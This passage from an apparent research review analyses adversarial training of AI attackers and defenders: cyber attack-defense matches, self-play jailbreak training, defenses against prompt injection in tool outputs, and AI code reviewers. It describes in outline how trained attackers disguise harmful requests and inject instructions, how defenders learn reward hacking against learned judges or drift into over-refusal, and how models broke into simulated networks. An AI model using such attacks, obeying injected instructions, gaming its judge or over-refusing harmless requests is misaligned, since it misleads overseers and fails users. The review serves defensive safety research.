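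The researchers first tested the method on a single machine without a defender. Unguided agents succeeded in 2 of 15 runs (13.3%), agents with advice from fixed rules in 3 of 15 (20.0%), and agents with advice written by a language model in 6 of 14 (42.9%). According to the abstract, the method raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but 20.0% is the rate with rule-based advice. The gain over unguided agents is larger, though the difference between 2 of 15 and 6 of 14 could plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.11).

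They then ran attack-defense matches on the two easiest *CAIBench* machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, with alias1 in every role. The remaining matches in each pairing were draws:

| Team and opponent | Cowsay, won / lost | Pingpong, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Guided attacker only, against no guidance | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Guided defender only, against no guidance | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
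| Both guided separately, against no guidance | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both guided with shared information, against no guidance | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |
| Shared information, against separate guidance | 55.0% / 15.0% | 42.9% / 14.3% |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that sharing one graph between attacker and defender works best on both machines, but against unguided teams on Cowsay it did worse than guiding only the defender or guiding both agents separately. Guiding only the attacker led to more losses than wins on both machines. The researchers suspect that guided attackers kept following a recommended path after it had stopped working because they gave more weight to the advice in their instructions than to what they could see. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, it would be a serious weakness against a defender that changes the machine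 during play.

The paper reports 25 matches per pairing, which would make every percentage a multiple of 4, but the published percentages fit 17 to 22 matches instead. The most lopsided result, 55% to 15%, would then be 11 wins to 3 in 20 matches. If the two agents were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time in a single comparison, and the chance of finding one somewhere among the table's ten comparisons is higher.

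The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the game theory. Agents in the shared configuration used the same graph and could see each other's context, the running record of what each had done. Two agents that only shared their findings might have improved as much, and the researchers report no results for an unguided team that shared context.

The advice exists only in the prompt, so it disappears when the match ends. Huang and colleagues' hardening loop preserves only the patched software between rounds. In both cases the next match begins with the same attacker and defender, so these experiments can't show whether two models would become overspecialized to each other.

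### Recent tests with and without active defenders

Attack ability has risen quickly since these matches. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a 2026 RAND report, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave Claude Code hacking challenges that RAND had earlier tried on people. The human participants had eight hours and AI chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. By April 2026, Claude Code with two newer models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The success rates of Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can attack or defend.

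In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models got into its hardest range, a simulated company network, on every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not deliberately built a way in, and the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), notes that the network had passed a security design review. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

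This is strong evidence that the models can find and follow a long route through a well-secured network. But nobody was monitoring the network, so the test didn't measure whether a security team would have noticed an intruder during those five hours, whether the model could have recovered after losing access, or whether a defender using the same model would have found and closed the route first. It also didn't measure how much a defender's countermeasures would disrupt the company's ordinary work. The 15-minute matches do include a defender, but they end long before an attack like this one could finish.

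Other recent benchmarks also focus on attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) measures how well agents break into web applications and move through company networks. Some agents got past the protective software on individual machines, but that software is a fixed obstacle, unlike a defender who investigates what the attacker is doing.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. They recommend adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests are harder to build, cost more, and give results that depend on the defenders' skill. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments, AI defenders greatly reduced the attackers' success, which suggests that adding defenders could have a large effect on results.

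Scores for defenders depend just as heavily on the attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), a November audit of a simulated network-defense benchmark, reports tests of one defender against many attackers. Scores on this benchmark are negative, and closer to zero is better. The defender averaged −187 against the benchmark's standard attacker and about −99 against the weakest alternative, but −1,116 against an attacker called Wrecker. A rule-based defender did much better against Wrecker, averaging about −275. Testing the first defender only against the standard attacker would not have shown how badly it could do.

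## Small-scale joint training of language models for safety

Other research groups have changed the models' weights by training attackers and defenders against each other, using models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these models are small enough to train in a few hours on four graphics processors. The defenders usually resist published attacks better than the original models, but it is less clear how much of the improvement depends on the attacker continuing to learn, because training against a frozen attacker sometimes produces most of it.

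### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a self-play method from Liu and colleagues, one model both rewrites requests and answers them. The model reasons before each rewrite and each answer, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

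The attacker's rewards for these outcomes are the exact opposite of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also earn reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns additional reward for preserving the original request's intent.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game would answer every prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, worth −1 to the defender, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could do better by refusing everything, which would earn it at least 0, so it would not be at an equilibrium. The proof guarantees safety only as the judge defines it, and it does not guarantee usefulness. Liu and colleagues also note that it does not show that training will reach an equilibrium.

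To measure the effect of joint training, the researchers also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, and a defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. The attacker trained alone kept succeeding, but its attacks became repetitive, a problem known as mode collapse. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 of them into 35 published tactics, 86.3% fell under one tactic. With joint training, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. The attacker trained alone also preserved the intent of the original request in only about 60% of its rewrites, so some of its success came from changing the request.

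The evidence that self-play discovers new attacks is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on attacks from self-play and 8.6 on the attacks used for comparison. The main text says the attacker trained alone wrote the comparison attacks, but the appendix says the original model did. A model's perplexity on its own writing is normally low, so the difference doesn't show that the self-play attacks are new.

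The defender trained alone quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts. It refused more accurately in training than the self-play defender, but did worse on unfamiliar attacks. The table gives results for versions that also trained on 30,000 of the original model's answers, which helped preserve conversational ability. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful and harmless requests, and the HarmBench prompts here are attacks that researchers had already generated against other models.

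| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| | Defender only | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| | Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 86.4% | 27.8% | 99.2% |
| | Defender only | 56.6% | 15.9% | 99.2% |
| | Self-play | 48.9% | 16.1% | 97.9% |
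| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 67.5% | 25.9% | 98.4% |
| | Defender only | 25.9% | 13.7% | 94.1% |
| | Self-play | 21.4% | 14.4% | 93.6% |

Near-perfect training scores were a poor guide to results on WildJailbreak. But Liu and colleagues overstate in saying that self-play consistently does better on adversarial benchmarks. On Llama, the defender trained alone did better on six of the nine measures of harmful requests and on both measures of harmless ones.

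The comparison also changes two things at once, by adding an attacker and letting it learn. According to the appendix, the defender trained alone saw only plain requests, while in self-play the attacker rewrote half of them. Unsurprisingly, the model with no practice on disguised requests handled them worse. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the attacker's learning, because it didn't include a comparison with a frozen attacker.

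Including harmless requests in training did not reliably prevent over-refusal either. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play reduced attack success against Llama on WildJailbreak to 2.4%, the lowest of any Llama model in the study, but the model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests.

### AdvGame: separate models and pairwise judgments

Paulus and colleagues developed AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, with separate weights. A judge model compares two outputs and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. The researchers prefer comparisons because language models are better at comparing answers than at assigning consistent scores.

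When the original request is harmful, the judge favors the answer that deflects better, by discussing the subject safely without providing what the user asked for. When the request is harmless, it favors the more helpful answer. The attacker also produces two rewrites at a time, and the judge compares the defender's answers to them. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the original request's meaning.

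The attacker's goal is not simply the opposite of the defender's. For a harmful request, the possible outcomes are:

| Defender's answer | Good for the defender | Good for a zero-sum attacker | Good for AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful help | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gibberish | No | Yes | No |

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum attacker can win too easily by making the defender incoherent. The defender then gets less practice at recognizing disguised harm. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so neither side benefits if the defender produces gibberish.

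This is a good objection to reversing AdvGame's own quality judgments, but it applies less directly to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard classifies gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, Self-RedTeam's attacker gains less from gibberish than from a harmful answer. When the request is harmless, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish because the defender receives full reward for it, so the defender could learn to give useless answers.

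The experiments don't isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum reward. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses individual scores. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 22.3% for the AdvGame version, but the two also differ in their judges and in whether the attacker and defender share a model.

### AdvGame's equilibrium argument

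Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Both models pay a penalty for moving away from their starting versions, with a weight β. For a given prompt, the defender's best probability for each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

This gives the defender a single best set of probabilities for each prompt, however often the attacker sends it. Given the defender's best answers, the same reasoning gives a single best attacker for each original request, and together they form the equilibrium.

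Treating each model as a table of separate probabilities also overlooks a limit on what the real defender knows. The best defender in such a table needs to know the original request, but the real defender sees only the rewritten one, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one can have the same wording. If the wording usually comes from harmful requests, the defender should deflect. The attacker can then gain by using it for harmless requests, and switch back to harmful ones once answering becomes the better policy. The defender's best response depends on how often the attacker uses the wording for each purpose, so the uniqueness argument no longer applies and the two sides could cycle. The check on meaning should make such overlaps less common but doesn't rule them out.

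Even a unique equilibrium may be unreachable by training. The earlier game f(x, y) = xy has one, yet simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. AdvGame's penalties could help with this. If each player in that game also pays a penalty of β/2 times the square of its own number, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − ηβ)² + η²

With η and β both at 0.1, this is 0.9901, so the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. That is a good reason to include a penalty, but the calculation doesn't carry over to large neural networks.

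### What made AdvGame's defender stronger

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam in tests by Paulus and colleagues. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o judging the attacks. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard (higher is better) |
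|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, individual scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Training the attacker instead of keeping it frozen cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%. But training against the frozen attacker, which had learned only to produce the right format, already achieved between 82% and 99% of AdvGame's total reduction in attack success on these three tests. Pairwise judgments and weight averaging made more difference than training the attacker. Weight averaging makes the process more stable by using a running average of each model's recent weights to generate the training examples.

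AdvGame's defender also resisted attack methods it had not trained against. Paulus and colleagues tested it with three automated methods that adapt to the model they attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% on the original model to 7.2% on the defender, and TAP's fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time with ten tries per request. The defender resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as it resisted the attacker it trained with, which is fairly strong evidence that its resistance was not limited to that attacker.

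GCG, the third method, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. Its attacks contain unreadable text, while AdvGame's penalty keeps the attacker used in training close to ordinary language. The defender's robustness appears to extend to new attackers that write readable prompts, but less to attacks unlike those it trained on.

The Llama results were less favorable. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. A developer who used only XSTest, an over-refusal test of harmless questions with alarming words, would have missed this problem, because the share answered there rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the added refusals to a weaker Llama attacker that produced too few difficult harmless requests, though they did not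 test this by giving the Llama defender a stronger attacker.

Over-refusal can be much worse. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, a Llama defender from an earlier method that alternates between training two separate models. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, but it answered just 11.2% of the disguised harmless requests.

### MAGIC: taking turns with a trained attacker

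In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also use separate models, but freeze each one while the other trains for 15 steps. The safety reward is zero-sum. Before this alternating training, they train the attacker on examples, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks.

Their theorem is stronger than the one for Self-RedTeam. It assumes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally even to prompts the attacker never sends. All of the defender's possible answers are then safe, not just safe on average. A standard language model can't meet this condition exactly, because it assigns a nonzero probability to every possible text, including harmful ones.

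Wen and colleagues compared joint training with two simpler methods on Qwen2.5 7B. One trained the defender on plain requests without an attacker, and the other used a frozen attacker:

| Defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
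| Joint training | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's ordinary answers with those of a reference model. Joint training gave the weakest defense of the three methods on WildJailbreak, but the best balance between safety and usefulness. In AdvGame, by contrast, training the attacker improved safety and left the quality of ordinary answers about the same.

The results without an attacker also conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. Before the extra training on ordinary answers, their defender-only version of the same Qwen model still failed on 59.4% of WildJailbreak attacks, while answering 98.5% of the disguised harmless requests. Training on plain requests thus led to poor generalization in their study and to heavy over-refusal in the other. The studies used different judges and training algorithms, so the failure Liu and colleagues observed may depend on their setup.

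MAGIC's defender improved against every outside attack method that Wen and colleagues tried, but many attacks still succeeded. The success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3% for PAIR and from 75.0% to 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated method. In attacks spread over several turns of conversation, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

The researchers also tested attackers saved at different stages of training against defenders saved at different stages. Attackers improved early on, then the defenders caught up and the results leveled off, which Wen and colleagues interpret as an equilibrium. The same pattern could appear if the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attacks, and the test can't rule this out because every attacker came from the same training run.

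### CoDeL: a searching attacker with fixed weights

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) train agents to resist prompt injections hidden in the material their tools return. Only the defender's weights change. The attacker is a search program that prompts a fixed language model for attacks, tries them on the current defender and records the ones that succeed. The defender trains on those attacks, and the search resumes against the updated version.

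The reward penalizes the defender for staying safe by abandoning the user's task. At each step, the defender gains 2 points for identifying and refusing an injected instruction and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. The defender therefore gains 3.2 points if it resists an attack and continues the task, but loses 0.5 if it resists and wastes the step.

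CoDeL shows especially clearly that a training score can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually reached zero. When they trained a second defender against the searching attacker, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. But in the final evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the first defender and 4.2% against the second. The second defender also completed more tasks without attacks, 77.9% compared with 70.4%.

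On Llama, three other defenses had lower attack success rates on AgentDojo than CoDeL's 5.1%, but they completed fewer tasks under attack. One of them, TSGuard, let 3.4% of attacks succeed but completed no tasks, while CoDeL's defender completed 79.7%. CoDeL's Qwen defender completed more tasks without attacks than the original model did. The gain may come partly from practice on similar tasks, since its training included successful runs without attacks.

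Yang and colleagues then tested the defender on AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that adapt to the defense in use. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time and ASPI's 12.4%. These rates are two to three times the rate on AgentDojo, but lower than those against the three other defenses tested. The results are useful evidence that the defender resists new attackers, though both sets are built on AgentDojo, so the tasks were probably familiar to it. The attacks in a third set, LatentDojo, were new to the defender, but they came from CoDeL's own search program running against a frozen defender, not from an independent attacker.

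### One shared model or two

Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender, largely because a second model would roughly double the memory required. They found it critical to normalize the attacker's and defender's rewards separately so that the model could learn from both.

A single network can in principle learn to write attacks under one set of instructions and refuse harmful requests under another. Wen and colleagues argue that training both roles in one network inevitably creates conflicting updates because the roles have opposite goals, but "inevitably" is too strong. Although the updates may interfere because both change the same weights, Self-RedTeam's improvements show that interference doesn't prevent learning.

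Paulus and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a model is unsafe as a defender if it writes harmful attacks when prompted. Even if training works well, a user might be able to put the released model back into its attacker role. With separate models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. The attacker can also start from a model without safety training, as it did in AdvGame's Llama experiments.

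The benchmark results don't settle the disagreement. On Qwen2.5 7B, Wen and colleagues report 2.3% attack success for MAGIC on the WildGuardTest benchmark, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. But MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, its specially prepared attacker and its training schedule. AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways too. The issue doesn't arise for CoDeL, because its attacker doesn't learn by updating its weights.

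### Learned judges as a source of error

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all use language models as judges, so a defender can learn to score well with its judge without becoming equally safe.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses one in ten of those, so the reported rate is 36%. If training removes every harmful answer that the judge catches, the reported rate falls to zero while 4% of answers remain harmful. The attacker will not expose the remaining harmful answers, because it gets no reward for an answer that the judge labels safe. A held-out attacker won't reveal them either if the same judge scores the test.

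Optimization can also magnify a small bias. If AdvGame's judge prefers one answer to another with probability P, then at the idealized equilibrium the odds of the defender giving the first answer rather than the second change by a factor of

(P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

Paulus and colleagues use β = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If the judge prefers the worse of two answers 60% of the time, the odds shift toward that answer by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

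In the AdvGame experiments, using individual scores or a smaller judge led to higher rewards during training. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the intended task. The higher rewards alone are weak evidence of this because the judges differed, as the researchers note for the individual scores. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4o classified more answers as harmful when the defender had been trained with individual scores.

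Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam had merely adapted to its judge, WildGuard, by training a model with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluating it with WildGuard. This model did better than the one trained with WildGuard on eight of eleven measures, although it answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The result is good evidence against overfitting to WildGuard alone, but the two judges could make some of the same mistakes.

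Liu and colleagues also treat four benchmarks as independent of any judge because the prompts have predefined labels. This is less convincing, since the labels only mark whether a request is harmful, and something still has to classify the answer. According to their appendix, they also cut answers to 512 tokens before classifying them, so the classifier could miss harmful material later in a long answer.

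MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard both to train the defender and for its main safety tests. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the original Qwen2.5 7B's answers harmful, compared with 1.9% for MAGIC's defender. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate without any added attack was similar for the original model, at 25.6%, but about seven times as high for the defender, at 13.4%.

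MAGIC's 1.9% is not a reliable estimate of how often its defender gives harmful answers, but this doesn't prove that MAGIC learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. Self-RedTeam's standard training used WildGuard, yet its rates in the same two tests also differed, at 4.7% and 19.4%. GPT-4o may be stricter about partial refusals, the two specialized judges may miss similar answers, or other test settings may have differed.

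Estimates of Self-RedTeam's benefit also vary with who runs the test. All three groups used PAIR to attack Qwen2.5 7B before and after Self-RedTeam training:

| Tested by | Original | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

Every group found an improvement, but the method's developers found the largest one, and the two groups with competing methods found smaller ones. Differences in judges and attack settings could explain the gap even if the researchers were unbiased.

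## Joint training judged by running code

Most of the small-scale safety experiments relied on language models to decide who had won, and those judges make mistakes. In software security, a computer can often determine the winner by running the program and trying the attack. Pahwa and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used this method in October 2026 to train AI code reviewers against AI attackers that add known kinds of flaw to real applications. They trained several attackers and defenders side by side, so their experiments also test whether a population does better than a single pair.

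### The game and its rewards

All attackers and defenders started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers left its weights unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the model's behavior. Each side had four adapters.

In each round, the training program chooses a place in an application, an ordinary development task and a class of weakness. Two attackers each write a code change that completes the task. In 70% of rounds, each change must also introduce a weakness of that class, and in the rest it must introduce none. All four defenders then read each change and report how confident they are that it is vulnerable.

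An attacker earns nothing unless its change passes a series of checks. If it does, the attacker earns

reward = 1 − q

where q is the average confidence that the four defenders place in the correct answer. In the paper's worked example, q is 0.68 for one attacker's change and 0.32 for the other's, so the attackers earn 0.32 and 0.68. The training program credits each attacker with the difference between its own reward and the other's, here −0.36 and +0.36. Both attackers had the same task and faced the same defenders, so neither gets credit for drawing an easy task. Two defenders then review the same saved change and learn from the difference between their own rewards.

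Running the code decides which answer is correct, but the size of the attacker's reward depends on the defenders. The formula also rewards an attacker for making the defenders suspicious of harmless changes. This gives the defenders practice at avoiding false alarms, and their reward includes a penalty meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%.

Every 50 rounds, the program replaces the weakest adapter on each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. An adapter's rating also improves if it behaves differently from its peers, which should make mode collapse less likely.

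### What the checks establish

A change must apply cleanly, build, pass the application's existing tests and complete the development task. If the change is supposed to be vulnerable, a script that the researchers prepared before training must also successfully attack the running application. The researchers used a place in the code only if the script succeeded on a weakened version and failed on the original. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists and that an outsider can reach it, much as a captured flag proves a break-in. The attacker gains nothing by breaking the application, so this game avoids the problem that Paulus and colleagues saw in rewarding gibberish.

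The researchers also compared these attacks with static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the program. In a sample of 600 changes, static analysis flagged 35 of the 191 on which the attack failed (18.3%) and missed 19 of the 409 on which it succeeded (4.6%). If static analysis had set the rewards, attackers could have been rewarded for flaws that nobody had shown to be exploitable. Some of those 35 changes may still contain real flaws that the script could not trigger, so 18.3% is not a reliable error rate for static analysis.

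A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the scripts test only for the classes of weakness that the researchers chose and can miss a flaw that takes several steps to exploit. Reviewers hand-checked 60 changes that had passed as harmless and judged that 2 arguably weakened security, both in ways the scripts did not cover. A defender that flagged those 2 changes would have lost reward even though it was arguably right. Because the sample is small, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be as high as 11%.

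### Results on familiar and unfamiliar applications

The main experiment used one application for training, a bookmark manager written in TypeScript. The researchers then tested the defenders on new changes to that application and on four applications in other programming languages, with 100 pairs of vulnerable and harmless changes for each. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable changes a defender flags and the share of harmless changes it lets through. Guessing gives 50%.

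| Training | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised, on labeled examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Joint, but with a frozen attacker | — | 60.8% |
| Joint, single pair | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Joint, four separate pairs voting | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Joint, population without same-task comparison | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Joint, population with same-task comparison | 87.0% | 64.8% |

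The full method beat supervised training by 13.0 points on the training application but by only 5.5 on the unseen ones. Joint training therefore taught the defender some skills that work on other applications, but more than half of its advantage did not carry over.

Part of the drop may come from a badly set alarm threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate, the defender caught 53.0% of flaws, compared with 42.4% after supervised training. These figures appear to be for the unseen applications. If so, the defender's balanced accuracy at that threshold would be (53.0 + 90.0) / 2 = 71.5%. A developer would need labeled examples from a new application to find that threshold.

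The defender trained against a frozen attacker still gained 1.5 of the 5.5 points over supervised training, so Pahwa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent". But most of the gain, 4.0 points, did disappear, whereas in AdvGame a frozen attacker produced most of the improvement.

The defender trained with a single adapting attacker did only 0.6 points better than the one trained with a frozen attacker, which is less than the typical variation of about 1.5 points between training runs. Adaptation seems to have helped much more when combined with a population.

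Most of the population's benefit also came from the same-task comparison. A population without that comparison beat the single pair by 1.1 points, and adding it gained another 2.3. Another version kept the population but compared two attempts by the same adapter. It reached 62.4%, or 64.4% with twice as many attempts. Much of the full method's advantage may therefore come from efficiency, since it let each adapter see twice as many different tasks for the same amount of testing.

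Keeping the population varied made training more reliable. The full method collapsed in 1 of 12 runs. Collapse includes cases where the defender accepts or rejects nearly everything and cases where all the attackers use one strategy. Without the tournament and the reward for being different, 5 of 12 runs collapsed and balanced accuracy on unseen applications fell to 63.6%. OpenAI also reports that training GPT-Red against several defenders made its attacks more diverse.

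The 5.5-point gain is probably real, since it comes from 12 training runs and the full method beat supervised training on each of the four unseen applications. Still, 64.8% is a modest score, given that a simple program reached 57.9% by counting only surface features of each change, such as its size and the number of conditions it added or removed. When shown pairs with one vulnerable and one harmless member, the defender judged both correctly 41.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

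Adding six applications and five classes of weakness to the training material also raised balanced accuracy on the unseen applications, from 64.8% to 67.6%. That 2.8-point gain is nearly as large as the population's 3.4-point advantage over a single pair, but one of the unseen applications now shared a programming language with some of the training material.

### Progress against old and current opponents

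During training, the researchers tested each side against the other's original version. The attackers' success rate rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. But against the current defenders, the attackers' success rate averaged 14%, with no significant trend over 1,000 rounds.

These results are consistent because an attack's success depends on both sides. If attackers and defenders improve at about the same pace, each does better against old opponents, but the attackers' success rate against current defenders stays about the same. Matches between saved versions show this pattern. Late attackers got past early defenders about 38% of the time, early attackers got past late defenders about 5% of the time, and attackers facing defenders from the same stage succeeded at a rate near the 14% average.

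The improvement against the starting versions rules out the possibility that results against the current opponent were level because both sides had stopped learning. Cycling through old strategies also looks unlikely to explain most of the level result, because the final defender caught 94.2% of the attacks that had fooled earlier defenders.

The attackers' rise from 19% to 37% is harder to interpret because the paper gives the same two figures for a separate experiment, in which attackers trained against defenders that never changed. Fixed defenders should be easier to beat, so that experiment would be weaker evidence about joint training. The matches between saved versions don't have this ambiguity.

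The defender's training reward is a poor measure of progress because it depends on what the current attackers do. Suppose attackers use three kinds of flaw equally often, and the defender catches half of each. The attackers then settle on one kind and stop improving. If the defender learns to catch 95% of that kind, its detection rate in training rises from 50% to 95%, but across all three kinds it catches only (95 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 65%. The reward could rise even if the defender learned nothing, if the attackers settled on a kind it already caught more often than the others.

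A frozen attacker is an extreme case of stalling, since it never improves after the first round begins. Because attackers can stall, Pahwa and colleagues judged progress against fixed opponents. One was a held-out attacker from a separate training run, and the defender reached 62.3% balanced accuracy against it. This is encouraging, but that attacker was trained with the same method, so it may attack in ways similar to those the defender had already seen. The paper gives no other defender's score on the same changes, so the result does not show how much joint training helped.

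A second set of experiments, on jailbreaks, compares several defenders against the same attacker. The defender screens requests before they reach another model, and a learned classifier judges the results instead of running code. The final attacker got past WildGuard, which it had not trained against, and obtained a harmful answer 27.8% of the time. It succeeded 18.6% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 9.3% of the time against the jointly trained defender.

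Some of the jointly trained defender's lead over WildGuard seems specific to the attacker it trained with. On that attacker's prompts, WildGuard let through 3.0 times as many successful attacks as the defender did. On WildGuardTest, whose prompts came from outside the training, attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time with WildGuard and 4.6% with the defender, a ratio of 1.9. The two tests used different judges and counted success differently, so the gap between the ratios is only suggestive. The defender did better than WildGuard on both tests, which is evidence that it also improved more generally.

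### Known weaknesses, hard cases and false alarms

In the code experiments, the researchers gave the attackers a class of weakness to add and a place where they knew a weakness was possible, so the attackers never looked for new kinds of flaw. The main experiment used seven classes, and the test on unseen applications covered three of them. The applications and languages in that test were new to the defender, but the kinds of flaw were not. Neither the training nor the test included flaws that an attacker assembles over several separate changes.

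Balanced accuracy also varied among the three classes. It was 68.0% for path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files that should be off limits, and 64.7% for cross-site scripting, which makes a web page run an attacker's code. It was lowest, at 61.7%, for missing authorization, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something. That class is probably harder because the reviewer has to notice that a check is missing.

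*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from outside the project, collects 184 published security advisories about widely used open-source projects. An AI agent receives an advisory's title and description and the vulnerable code. It must identify where outside input enters the program and where the flaw takes effect, both to within five lines. In the hardest group, the path between those points has at least nine steps.

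For this test, Pahwa and colleagues trained a different model, with 9 billion parameters, to search whole projects. It found 23 of 172 advisories, compared with 10 after supervised training and 7 with no training. That is a large relative improvement, but it still missed 87% of the advisories, including 30 of the 31 hardest.

An untrained model three times as large found 4 of those 31, and the best agent that Ji and colleagues tested found 7. The agents ran in different software, which can greatly affect results on this benchmark. One model found 2 of the hardest advisories in one agent program and 4 in another. Even so, one success in 31 is very little evidence that joint training helps with complicated flaws.

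False alarms are a more immediate obstacle to using such a reviewer. The tests contained equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless changes, whereas most changes to real software are harmless. On the training application, the defender had a true-positive rate of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Suppose it reviews 10,000 changes, of which 1% are vulnerable:

correct alarms: 0.84 × 100 = 84

false alarms: 0.10 × 9,900 = 990

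precision: 84 / (84 + 990) = 7.8%

If 1% of changes were vulnerable, a developer would investigate about 12 false alarms for every real flaw. If 5% were vulnerable, precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 30.7%. On the unseen applications, with the 53.0% detection rate and the same false-positive rate, precision at 1% would drop to 53 / (53 + 990), or about 5.1%.

The defender is not accurate enough to block changes on its own, but it could still help a team decide what to check first. In this example, a team that investigated every alarm would check 1,074 changes instead of 10,000 and find 84 of the 100 flaws.

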